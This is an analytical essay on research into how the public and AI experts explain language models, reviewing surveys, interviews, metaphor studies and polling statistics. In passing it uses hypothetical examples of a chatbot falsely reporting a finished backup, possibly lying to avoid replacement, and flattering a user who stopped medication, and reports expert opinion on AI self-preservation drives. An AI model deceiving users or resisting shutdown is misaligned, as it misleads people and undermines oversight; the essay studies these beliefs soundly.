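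In one study, 150 college students judged 200 statements from ten fields, including astronomy, evolution and mechanics, as "true" or "false" as quickly as possible. Intuition and science agree on half the statements, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on the other half, such as "the Earth revolves around the sun". Both halves used the same kinds of sentence, so difficult wording could not explain a difference between them. Bonar's *Science Fact or Fiction* reports that the students were slower and less accurate on the conflicting statements in all ten fields. The average delay was almost half a second, according to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*. In an earlier version of the study with 65 students, described in Shtulman and Valcarcel's *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), students answered questions about matter correctly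 90% of the time when intuition agreed with science and 61% when it didn't.

Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that scientific knowledge suppresses earlier intuitions without removing them. Two findings count against the alternative explanation that students take longer to recall counterintuitive facts because they learned them less firmly. According to Scientific American, the students with the best overall scores were especially slow on statements where science and intuition conflict. And in an experiment by other researchers that Shtulman and Valcarcel cite, Yale biology professors were slower and made more mistakes when judging whether plants were alive than when judging animals, although they had almost certainly learned well that plants are alive.

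Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, tested for another intuition, closer to the agent picture. Physical scientists normally reject explanations of nature in terms of purpose. When asked to judge such explanations under time pressure, they became more inclined to accept unwarranted ones, for example that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. A second study found the same tendency in humanities academics. According to The Psychologist, these academics accepted fewer of the explanations than college students did, but no more than the physical scientists. Long education of any kind seems to weaken the intuition, while training in physical science does not weaken it further.

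Neither experiment can say how far real expertise goes. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, repeated the statement test with 104 students and 48 older adults, who included ten science professors. The older adults were about as accurate as the students, yet their delay on conflicting statements was longer, at 0.69 seconds against 0.36. Decades of living with the correct theories had not removed it. The results for the professors are harder to interpret:

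| Older adults | Loss of accuracy on conflicting statements | Extra time on conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| Science professors | 9 percentage points | 0.46 seconds |
| Humanities professors | 13 percentage points | 0.82 seconds |
| Other occupations | 20 percentage points | 0.72 seconds |

Shtulman and Harrington treat the delays as comparable because the differences were not statistically significant. With only ten science professors, though, the study could easily have missed a real reduction of a third. Shtulman and Young (2024) also point out, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, that the scientists in both this study and the research by Kelemen and her colleagues mostly answered questions outside their own specialities. A string theorist, for example, may think about the origins of moss no more often than anyone else does.

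None of these people were asked about language models, so applying the results to beliefs about language models is an inference. It assumes that the agent picture corresponds to the childhood theory and the statistics picture to the later science. In its favour, people learn to explain each other's behaviour by wants and intentions when they are very young, and they learn about next-token prediction as adults, if at all. Everyday language may also preserve the earlier explanation, as Shtulman and Harrington suggest words like "sunrise" do for the idea that the sun moves. The phrase "it thinks" could do the same for the idea that a chatbot has a mind. The weakness of the comparison is that science has settled whether the sun orbits the Earth, whereas philosophers still disagree about whether an AI agent has goals, so a person who holds both pictures may not be mistaken.

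### Situations that bring out one picture

If people store both explanations, the setting is one thing that influences which they use. Shtulman and Young cite research in which medical settings led people to think of death as the end of bodily functions, while religious settings led them to think of it as a spiritual change. In their own experiment, 100 students judged statements such as "air has weight". Some saw scientific diagrams between the statements, and others saw everyday photographs of things like dumbbells. The diagrams made students somewhat more accurate, though no faster. By analogy, a programmer may favour the statistics picture when she is looking at a list of token probabilities, and the agent picture when she opens the chat window.

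Surprising output also affects how people see a model, and the effect depends on their experience. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) summarises a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react to nonsensical answers. People who had a background in computer science, or who used language models heavily, took an unpredictable answer for an error, went back to thinking of the system as a machine and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced such an answer of its own accord, found it uncanny and became afraid of AI in general.

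So a malfunction can push people with different backgrounds towards opposite pictures. The result fits the three-factor theory, because the novices had no mechanical explanation available. But the study compared different people, and showing that one person switches between pictures would require observing her repeatedly. It also combined technical education with heavy use, which might have separate effects. And nonsense is easier to recognise as a malfunction than a fluent falsehood, such as the chatbot telling the office manager in good English that it had made a backup. Even a programmer might find it harder to dismiss that as a glitch, and the incidents that matter most for oversight tend to involve such coherent behaviour.

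### Products that seem human by design

Developers also encourage the agent picture. Freire and colleagues use the term "anthropomorphic design" for deliberately giving a system human-like features, such as a name, a voice, emotional language or the use of "I". They distinguish this from anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret the system. A user of such a product may read that language models predict text and, on the same day, talk to one that says it is happy to help.

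Companies' descriptions of their products can have a similar effect. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* quotes Google's statement that its model Gemini "can understand, explain and generate high-quality code" and OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". The warning can support both pictures, because it should make readers less inclined to credit ChatGPT with understanding, yet its grammar presents ChatGPT as a writer.

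Outside the laboratory, Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT histories of 36 undergraduates. Of everything they measured, an apology from ChatGPT was the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week. The researchers think students respond to an apology from a machine much as they would to one from a person, and value seeing a failed exchange put right. That is plausible, but the data are correlations from a small group. An apology often comes with a second attempt at the answer, and students might return because that answer is better.

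People see agents even where nobody has added a name or a voice, so design can't be the whole explanation. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. Fluent language is probably a much stronger cue than a moving triangle, and a product would still answer questions in sentences if its developer removed the name, the "I" and the apologies.

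### Whether expertise removes the agent picture or hides it

The causes would affect the agent picture differently as a person becomes an expert. If people humanise a system mainly because they can't otherwise predict it, the agent picture should weaken as they learn how it works. If social responses are automatic, learning should change what people say about a chatbot but have little effect on how they behave towards it. If people keep their old explanations when they learn new ones, experts should give the statistics answer when they have time to think but lean towards the agent picture when rushed.

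The evidence so far is compatible with all of these. Experienced students blamed Dr. A.I. less, and technical users called nonsense an error, but we don't know what either group would have said in a hurry. Surveys of experts have the same limitation, since they record considered answers. The nearest evidence comes from a second experiment by Shtulman and Young, in which 138 students took a seven-minute lesson about either living things or matter. On the topic of the lesson, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements fell from 10 percentage points to 4. The students also answered faster, but their speed improved no more than it did on the topic they hadn't studied. The lesson apparently helped them choose the right answer without removing the conflict. However, a seven-minute lesson is weak evidence of what a career in a field would do.

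A better test would adapt the statement task to language models. The statements would need undisputed answers, which rules out "the chatbot has goals". Researchers could describe a chatbot that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. "If you insult it, its next reply may be colder" is true under either picture. "If you insult it today, it may be colder in a new conversation tomorrow" sounds right for an agent that can bear a grudge, but it is false of this chatbot. Researchers would ask engineers who train language models, heavy users without technical training, and novices to judge such statements with and without a time limit.

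If expertise removes the agent picture, the engineers should judge both kinds of statement equally fast, and hurrying them should cause no extra errors on the second kind. If expertise only hides that picture, they should be right but slow when they have time, and make more mistakes about grudges when hurried. The test would also need equally difficult technical statements unrelated to minds, in case the engineers are slower on harder facts in general. Ideally, researchers would test the same people before training and again some years later, because people who never found the agent picture natural may be more likely to become engineers.

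Researchers should measure automatic social responses separately. They could have the same engineers rate a chatbot's work, with half giving the rating to the chatbot itself and half to a different program. They could also vary whether the chatbot has a name and says "I". If the engineers answered every statement about grudges quickly and correctly, yet still gave kinder ratings when responding to the chatbot itself, especially when it had a name, their training would have changed their beliefs but not their habits. Their stated beliefs would then not predict how they treat the system.

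Some experts may keep the agent picture and use it openly. An engineer trying to find out why an agent keeps deleting files may deliberately take the intentional stance, and she would say so even with plenty of time to think. To distinguish her from someone with a suppressed intuition, researchers would have to ask what she expects the agent to do next and check whether she abandons the agent picture when it predicts badly.

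## Finding out what lay people believe

Few people already have a theory of how chatbots work. When a researcher asks for one, many form it on the spot, and their answer depends partly on the question. An office manager might say that her chatbot predicts text when asked how it works, but say that it was covering for itself when asked why it reported a backup that didn't exist. So a researcher's choice of method affects which beliefs people express, as well as how many people the study can reach.

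### Focus groups and interviews

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to study how lay users explain chatbots. In a focus group, a researcher leads several people through a discussion and then analyses what they said. The users had theories about how a chatbot works and where its knowledge comes from, what it is like, and what they could expect from it. They built these theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects.

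People often interpret technical terms in their own way, which can make questionnaire answers misleading. Someone who hears "machine learning" might reasonably suppose that a chatbot learns from her as a pupil would, although the model's weights stay fixed while she uses it. She could then agree that "chatbots learn" but mean something different from what the researcher meant. Focus groups are good at bringing out such private meanings but bad at measuring how common a belief is, because the members hear one another's answers. Others can pick up one confident person's comparison, and someone who thinks the chatbot wants something may keep quiet if the rest laugh at the idea.

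Interviewing people one at a time avoids this and lets the interviewer follow up on a puzzling answer. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) used only 21 interviews to identify four mental models of how chatbots and the services around them work. Interviews can reveal more when they start from a particular episode, because people then have to use their theory to explain it.

For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about manipulative chatbot replies. Each participant read 11 short scenarios based on real incidents, each with a manipulative and a neutral reply. In one scenario, a user says he has stopped taking his medication and feels he is on a spiritual path. In the manipulative reply, the chatbot says how proud it is of him, while in the neutral one it urges him to talk to a healthcare provider. The interviewers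 asked whether either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which one the participant preferred, and who was responsible for any manipulation.

Some participants thought the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group acknowledged that it had no inner states but still described its replies in ways that implied care, desire or disappointment. These last accounts are the closest thing in the research to a direct record of mixed theories. A participant with a computer science degree combined both kinds of explanation in a single remark, saying of a list of dubious references that the model was "hallucinating... making things up to look authoritative". "Hallucinating" is the usual technical term for false output, but "to look authoritative" gives the model a motive. He may have meant the motive literally, or as shorthand for saying that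 training had pushed the model towards confident answers.

Shi and colleagues don't report how many people gave each kind of explanation, so their study shows that hybrid accounts occur but not how common they are. The interview may also have encouraged participants to talk about motives. "Manipulative" and "deceptive" usually imply an intention, and when participants saw nothing manipulative, the interviewer gave them a definition of the tactic. A more neutral opening question would be "What do you think produced this reply?"

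People's accounts could also change within the hour. One woman at first found the chatbot's praise for a user who had stopped taking medication "heart-warming". After comparing it with the more responsible reply, she wondered whether the user might be making a mistake and said the first answer had deceived her. An interviewer who had stopped after her first reaction would have recorded a different opinion of the chatbot.

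### Metaphors

People may find it easier to say what AI is like than what it is. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for "the best metaphor for how AI works" and a reason for choosing it, and told them that accuracy was not the point. They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They had 11,790 metaphors after discarding answers that looked machine-written.

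Software grouped the metaphors by similarity of meaning, and the researchers then merged the groups by hand until 20 remained. The most common metaphors were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%), a robot (8%) and a computer (7%). Less common metaphors compared AI to a library, a genie, a child, a friend or a god. The public has no single picture of AI, since not much more than a tenth of the participants made any one comparison.

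To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to compare pronouns. For "AI is a teacher", their program hides the word "AI" and calculates how probable "he" or "she" would be in its place, compared with "it":

score = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

If "he" and "she" together had a probability of 0.6 and "it" had 0.2, the score would be log 3, or about 1.1. A metaphor with a score above zero counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, as people chose teachers, friends and assistants more often and computers and search engines less often. On a separate measure based on word meanings, the metaphors became warmer but suggested slightly less competence.

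These scores describe how people talk, which is only indirect evidence of what they believe. "AI is a thief" counts as human-like, but a person who chooses it may be complaining that companies trained their models on other people's work, without thinking that AI intends anything. Some individual warmth scores are also strange. "Its a computer predicting the next word It has no understanding" falls on the warm side, and "Like an imaginary friend" on the cold side. Such errors matter less for trends if they are about equally common every month.

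The bigger problem for studying mixed theories is that each person gave only one metaphor. If one participant chooses a calculator and another a friend, both ideas exist in the population, but perhaps nobody holds both. And because the researchers recruited new people each month, the trend doesn't show that any individual began to see AI as more human. A better study of mixed theories would ask each person for two metaphors, one for how a chatbot produces an answer and one for how it behaves in conversation, and then ask where each comparison fails. Someone who compared a chatbot to a friend might say that, unlike a friend, it doesn't care about her.

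### Ratings of mental capacities

Psychologists often study mind perception, the degree to which people see thought, planning or feeling in an entity, by asking people how far the entity has each of a list of mental capacities. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2024 survey in which 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI rated language models on 40 capacities, using a scale from 1 to 7. A statistical analysis then sorted the capacities into three groups by which ratings tended to rise and fall together.

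| Group of capacities | Examples | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Reasoning, knowing things, remembering things, doing computations | 4.60 |
| Emotional | Having intentions, holding beliefs, having free will, being self-aware | 1.75 |
| Physiological | Bodily states and sensations | 1.12 |

The researchers' informal label, "emotional", doesn't make clear that this group also included intentions and beliefs, which were not grouped with reasoning and knowledge. This is the result most relevant to the agent picture. People who attributed more intentions to a model also tended to attribute more feelings to it, which suggests that Lemoine was not unusual in linking the two. The averages also suggest that the typical participant thought a model can reason and know things but has hardly any intentions, a view that doesn't fit either of the two common pictures well.

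A high cognitive rating is weak evidence that someone holds the agent picture, because a person who thinks a language model only does arithmetic could still give it a 7 for "doing computations". "Remembering things" is also ambiguous, since people say that a phone remembers a number.

Many of the ratings also seem to be loosely held. About three-quarters of the participants had first watched a video of less than five minutes about language models. Those whose video presented the models as companions gave an average emotional rating of 2.15, compared with 1.62 for everyone else. Asking people how sure they are doesn't solve the problem, because a confident answer may reflect something they heard only minutes earlier. Participants who had watched any of the videos were more confident in their ratings than those who had watched none (4.95 against 4.47 on a 7-point scale), although those ratings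 were no higher on average.

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024), an earlier and better-known study, appears to contradict these low ratings. Most of its American participants attributed at least some subjective experience to language models, according to the summary in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* reports that people who used such tools more often were more likely to do so.

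But "at least some" is a low threshold. A later study, *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, had people rate ChatGPT's consciousness on a scale from 1 (it clearly does not have conscious experiences) to 100 (it clearly does). A person who answers 5 has attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT, but she may only be unwilling to rule it out. The two findings are compatible. If three-quarters of a group choose 2 on a 7-point scale and the rest choose 1, the average is only 1.75, even though most of them attributed something. Neither figure shows how many would assert that a chatbot has experiences. According to Live Science, the researchers also caution that lay people don't understand the concept of subjective experience as a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

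Averages can also hide opposite reactions. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which the same feature of a chatbot's conversation made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less. Suppose a chatbot admits that it might be wrong, and this raises half the consciousness ratings by 10 points and lowers the other half by 10. The average won't change, so a researcher who looked only at that would conclude that the admission affected no one.

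### Direct survey questions

Polls can reach a representative sample, and everyone answers the same questions. In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults and published the data. The analysis in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), on Punya Mishra's blog, gives these answers to a question about what an AI chatbot is doing when it responds to a user:

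| Answer | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

By this measure, only a minority of people think of a chatbot as a statistical text predictor, and far more think of it as a kind of search engine. Considering only "it predicts text" and "it has goals" therefore leaves out the most common lay explanation. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up stored facts may trust a false answer without believing either that it predicts text or that it has a mind.

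Even the 28% may be too high as an estimate of how many people know about next-word prediction. With four options, about 25% would choose the right one by guessing. The uneven spread of answers shows that people weren't all guessing, but some of the 28% must have guessed correctly. Regular users did no better, at 27%. However, the people who chose the database weren't entirely wrong, since many chatbots can search the web before they answer. The question allowed only one choice, so nobody could say that a chatbot does both.

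The same poll shows how technical vocabulary can mislead a researcher. When asked what "hallucination" means for an AI, 51% of respondents knew that it means making things up, but 21% thought it means that the AI "creates images in its mind". Someone who chose that answer might seem to believe that AIs have minds when she had only guessed at an unfamiliar term.

A much-quoted figure for the agent picture comes from *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), which reports a survey of 500 American users of language models run by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center in January 2025. In the survey, 40% thought it likely that models would "develop their own identity and goals" in the next decade, but only 11% thought it *very* likely. The centre put this question to just 239 of the 500, which gives a margin of error of 7.5 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere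 from about a third to nearly half. The question also combines identity with goals, and someone might expect one without the other. Most importantly, it is about the future, so people who answered "likely" may still think that today's models have no goals.

The centre used softer wording for present models, asking whether the model people use most "acts like it" understands them, or whether it ever "seems to" express empathy. Anyone could say yes to these questions without attributing a mind to the model. The results also depend heavily on which answers the researchers count as a yes. In the full table of answers, 70% said their model acts as if it understands them at least a small amount of the time. The centre's summary, *The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), reports 40% because it doesn't count people who answered "a small amount".

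Opinions about the competence of language models are changing so fast that answers to this kind of question soon go out of date. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 56% of users thought language models were smarter than themselves, up from 49% in the survey of January 2025. Beliefs about agency may not have changed in the same way.

### What two percentages can show

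Suppose a poll finds that 70% of people agree that a certain AI agent has no aims of any kind, and 45% agree that it wants to avoid being shut down. At least 15% must then have agreed with both statements, which contradict each other if people mean them literally. The poll doesn't show whether they did, so it wouldn't support a newspaper report that the public contradicts itself.

Imagine 100 respondents. Seventy of them hold the first belief and thirty don't. Even if all thirty hold the second belief, the other fifteen of the forty-five who hold it must come from the seventy. So at least 15 people hold both beliefs. At most 45 do, which would happen if everyone who thinks the agent wants to avoid shutdown also thinks it has no aims. In general, if a share *a* of people hold one belief and a share *b* hold another, the share who hold both lies between

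max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

Here the overlap could be anywhere from 15% to 45%, and the two percentages alone can't narrow that range. If the beliefs were unrelated, the overlap would be the product of the percentages, 31.5%. But people who think the agent has no aims are presumably less likely than others to think it wants something, so the true figure is probably lower. A sampling error of up to 3 points in each percentage would widen the range to between 9% and 48%.

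When the two shares add up to less than 100%, as they do in the real polls, there may be no overlap. About 27% of regular AI users said that a chatbot guesses the next word, and 40% of language model users expected models to develop their own identity and goals. Even if both figures described the same group of people, the share who held both beliefs could be anywhere from zero to 27%. The two beliefs would also be compatible, since the first is about today's chatbots and the second is about future ones.

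Results from a single survey don't necessarily show that anyone holds contradictory beliefs. In the January 2025 survey, the Imagining the Digital Future Center split its sample in two. Of the 261 people asked about control, 55% thought it likely that models would be controlled by human beings and responsive to human needs. Of the other 239, who were asked about goals, 40% expected models to have their own. These results seem to conflict, but nobody answered both questions. Even someone who said yes to both might have been thinking of something like an employee, who has her own goals and also a boss.

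Even the 15% of respondents guaranteed to have given contradictory answers in the invented poll would not all hold contradictory beliefs. Some respondents agree with almost any statement, and others misread a question or say "wants" without meaning it literally. The formula only counts pairs of answers, so a researcher still has to find out what those respondents believe.

### A survey that would find contradictions in individuals

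No published survey seems to ask the same people about both beliefs, check what they meant and ask them again later. Shi and colleagues came closest by recording hybrid accounts, but they gave no counts and did not repeat the interviews. In Chen and colleagues' study, each participant rated all 40 capacities, so the data could show who attributed both reasoning and intentions to models, but no item expressed the statistics picture. Macrine cites a systematic review that found people consistently ascribing beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial systems while acknowledging that the systems had none. This is strong evidence that people talk in both ways, but it doesn't show how literally they mean it. The University of Waterloo's announcement of the 2024 consciousness study listed changes in the same people's views over time as a subject for future research.

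A survey to fill this gap would need two statements about one named agent, as it works today, that can't both be true, such as "This program has no aims of any kind" and "This program sometimes tries to avoid being switched off because it wants to keep running". "It only predicts text" would be unsuitable because "only" is ambiguous. Respondents would mark each statement as true, false or unsure. Researchers would place other questions between the two and vary the order. They would also include a comparison pair on a dull subject, such as "The office printer keeps a copy of every page" and "The office printer never keeps copies". If 12% of people accepted both statements about the program and 5% accepted both about the printer, carelessness could plausibly account for 5 of the 12 percentage points.

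Respondents would also explain an episode in their own words. They might read about the missing backup and say why the program reported that it was complete. Half should do this before seeing the statements and half afterwards, in case the statements suggest an explanation. The people who classify the explanations shouldn't know how each respondent answered the rest of the survey.

The respondent would then be asked for a prediction, to test whether she uses her explanation. Suppose the office has already decided to replace the program tomorrow, whatever it reports, and has told the program so. Would it still make the false report? Someone who thinks it lied to protect itself should expect the false report to become less likely, because lying would no longer protect it, while someone who thinks training has made "backup complete" a probable sentence should expect little change. If a respondent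 writes that the program lied to save itself but expects no change, she may not have meant her explanation literally.

The researchers should still ask her directly, starting with an open question such as "What did you mean by 'wants'?" before offering her a choice between a literal meaning, a manner of speaking and a joke. They should wait until the end to show her both of her original answers and ask whether both can be true, because people who notice a conflict often reinterpret their words to remove it. If she explains that "no aims" was about the bare model and "wants" was about the finished product, her beliefs may have been compatible all along. If she says that she hadn't noticed the conflict and that one of the answers must be wrong, she held contradictory beliefs until then. Either reply is more believable if she gives the words the same meanings as she did before seeing the two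 answers together.

The same people would answer again a few weeks later. Someone who accepts both statements each time has a stable mixed theory. Someone who accepts only the first statement in March and only the second in April may be alternating between the two pictures, which a single survey could not show, or she may have changed her mind. A third or fourth round would help distinguish alternation from a lasting change.

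Repeating the questions also removes many false contradictions. Suppose respondents mark the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. A person who consistently believes that the program has no aims, and therefore wants nothing, will appear to accept both statements 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). The chance that she does so on two occasions is 0.09 × 0.09, or less than 1%. Real mistakes are less random, because someone who misreads a sentence once may misread it again. The follow-up questions about meaning would therefore still be necessary.

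If 1,000 people completed both rounds and 5% of them accepted both statements each time, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. The researchers could interview all 50 of those people.

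## What AI experts believe

People who build language models know about next-token prediction, so most of them have some version of the statistics picture. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked experts whether future AIs will have drives of their own and whether future AIs will be tools without goals. Unlike the polls of the public, this survey asked the same people about both beliefs. Field didn't ask the experts what they meant by their answers, and repeated the questions only once, in the same survey, after the experts had read a short text about AI.

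### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses (about 10%). Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of a Cambridge AI programme, who supplied most of the safety researchers. People who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to reply.

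The statements came from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, conducted with AI experts. Field used the language model Claude to pick out the interviewees' objections to worrying about AI, then turned the nine most common themes into statements, some for and some against. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

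| Statement (shortened) | Share agreeing | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
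| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

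Safety researchers and academics differed widely on whether people can always turn an AI off but only slightly on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, so the professions seem to disagree more about whether people could control AIs than about whether AIs will have drives. However, the averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, as they would be if only seven of them had answered. The percentages Field gives for occupations also fit a total of 86 people better than 111, and 87 people reached the last third of the survey.

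In Field's survey, respondents who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were more likely to think that the risks are overstated and that people could always turn AIs off. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. Those who expected AIs to have self-preservation drives were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe, which Field calls the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off an average of 3.4, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted anyone to build AGI.

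The tool view was more common among people who knew little about safety research. Field asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. According to the body of the paper, 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and the table of results puts 63% in a group who had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37% must have known at least a little about it, so the abstract understates the experts' knowledge when it says that only 21% had heard of it.

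Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Of the experts who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AIs more capable than people), 15% thought they could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Some of the relationships were also weak, such as the correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that answer.

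### Contradiction or disagreement

In Field's results, 37% of experts expected AIs to be tools without goals and 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge. By the overlap formula, the share who agreed with both could be anything from zero to 37%. Two imaginary groups of 100 experts show how different the same percentages can be:

| Answers | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agree only that AIs will be tools without goals | 37 | 0 |
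| Agree only that drives will emerge | 51 | 14 |
| Agree with both | 0 | 37 |
| Agree with neither | 12 | 49 |

The experts in Group A disagree with one another, but none of them holds contradictory beliefs. In Group B, everyone who believes that language models are tools without goals also expects them to have drives. The totals are the same for both groups, but the correlation between the answers is strongly negative in Group A (−0.78) and strongly positive in Group B (0.75).

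Group A is the better guess because Field found that experts who took the tool view on one question tended to take it on others. This suggests that many experts are fairly consistent and belong to different camps. The tendency may be weak, though, because Field's diagram of the two views includes any statistically significant correlation of 0.25 or more. If the correlation between agreeing with the two statements were −0.25, about 13 experts in 100 would still agree with both, or roughly a third of those who expect goalless tools. At −0.5, about 7 in 100 would.

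The camps are not sharply divided either. If half the experts had answered 1 and half 5, the standard deviation, which measures how spread out answers are, would have been 2. It was 1.07 for the statement about tools and 1.03 for the one about drives, so most people must have chosen 2, 3 or 4. Someone who mildly agrees with two conflicting statements may only be unsure. An expert could also agree with both without contradiction if she took "future AIs" to mean those of the next few years and "sufficiently advanced AIs" to mean something that may never exist.

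In the survey, 43% said that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% said that researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. These beliefs are compatible, so the overlap doesn't prove that respondents were confused. For example, a doctor can think that newspapers exaggerate a disease and still want her colleagues to watch for it.

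Larger surveys contain evidence of both camps and of individuals with mixed opinions. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 researchers, of whom 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. When asked for their single greatest worry, 5% of those who thought it inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Hype was the greatest worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. An average across all respondents would hide these differences between people.

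However, O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a study in which Bao, Calice and Brossard grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Many AI scientists are therefore both hopeful and afraid, so separate percentages for hope and fear would not show two opposing camps. The two beliefs are compatible, just as a drug can be both effective and dangerous.

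### Fear of catastrophe without the agent picture

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents wanted researchers to be concerned about catastrophe and 37% expected AIs to be tools without goals, so at least 14% must have agreed with both. Someone can hold both views consistently, because a tool without goals can still help a terrorist make a weapon, or fail while running part of a power grid. One respondent named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing risk, rather than "evil AI destroying humanity".

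Other experts also put great weight on misuse. In late 2025, 272 experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and can revise their estimates.

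Assuming no new precautions, the experts estimated on average a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues define this risk as people deliberately using AI to cause harm, so it doesn't require the AI to want anything. The average estimate for misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people didn't intend, was about 17%. The estimate for a third category, dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%, but this category covers harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so an expert's high estimate could reflect concern about any of them.

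These figures are estimates of catastrophe, which includes events short of human extinction, such as a sufficiently expensive cyberattack. The experts' estimates for different risks may also overlap, because an AI that helps someone design a bioweapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Still, a study that assumed everyone who feared an AI catastrophe believed in the agent picture would misclassify many of them.

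The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues had similar results. The most common greatest worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%), while 4% named alignment and control and 3% named existential risk. One researcher worried about how people use far more "stupid" AI for their own benefit, rather than about a rogue superintelligence like HAL 9000. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, but the question is weak evidence for this because it allowed only one worry. Somebody who worries most about fraud may also think a rogue AI quite likely, so the 3% doesn't conflict with the 77% in Field's survey. The answers also predate most of today's AI agents.

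More recent opinion seems to favour caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. Some may fear what the systems will want and others what people will do with them, so support for a slowdown is poor evidence that researchers hold either view.

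### Subjective experience

Two years after Lemoine said that LaMDA could feel, most AI researchers still thought it very unlikely that any AI system could. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults. By subjective experience they meant having a point of view of one's own, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure and pain. Some participants estimated how likely it was that an AI system with such experience would exist by certain dates, and participants also gave the chance that there would never be one. These were the median answers:

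| Estimate | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Chance that one will never exist | 10% | 25% |

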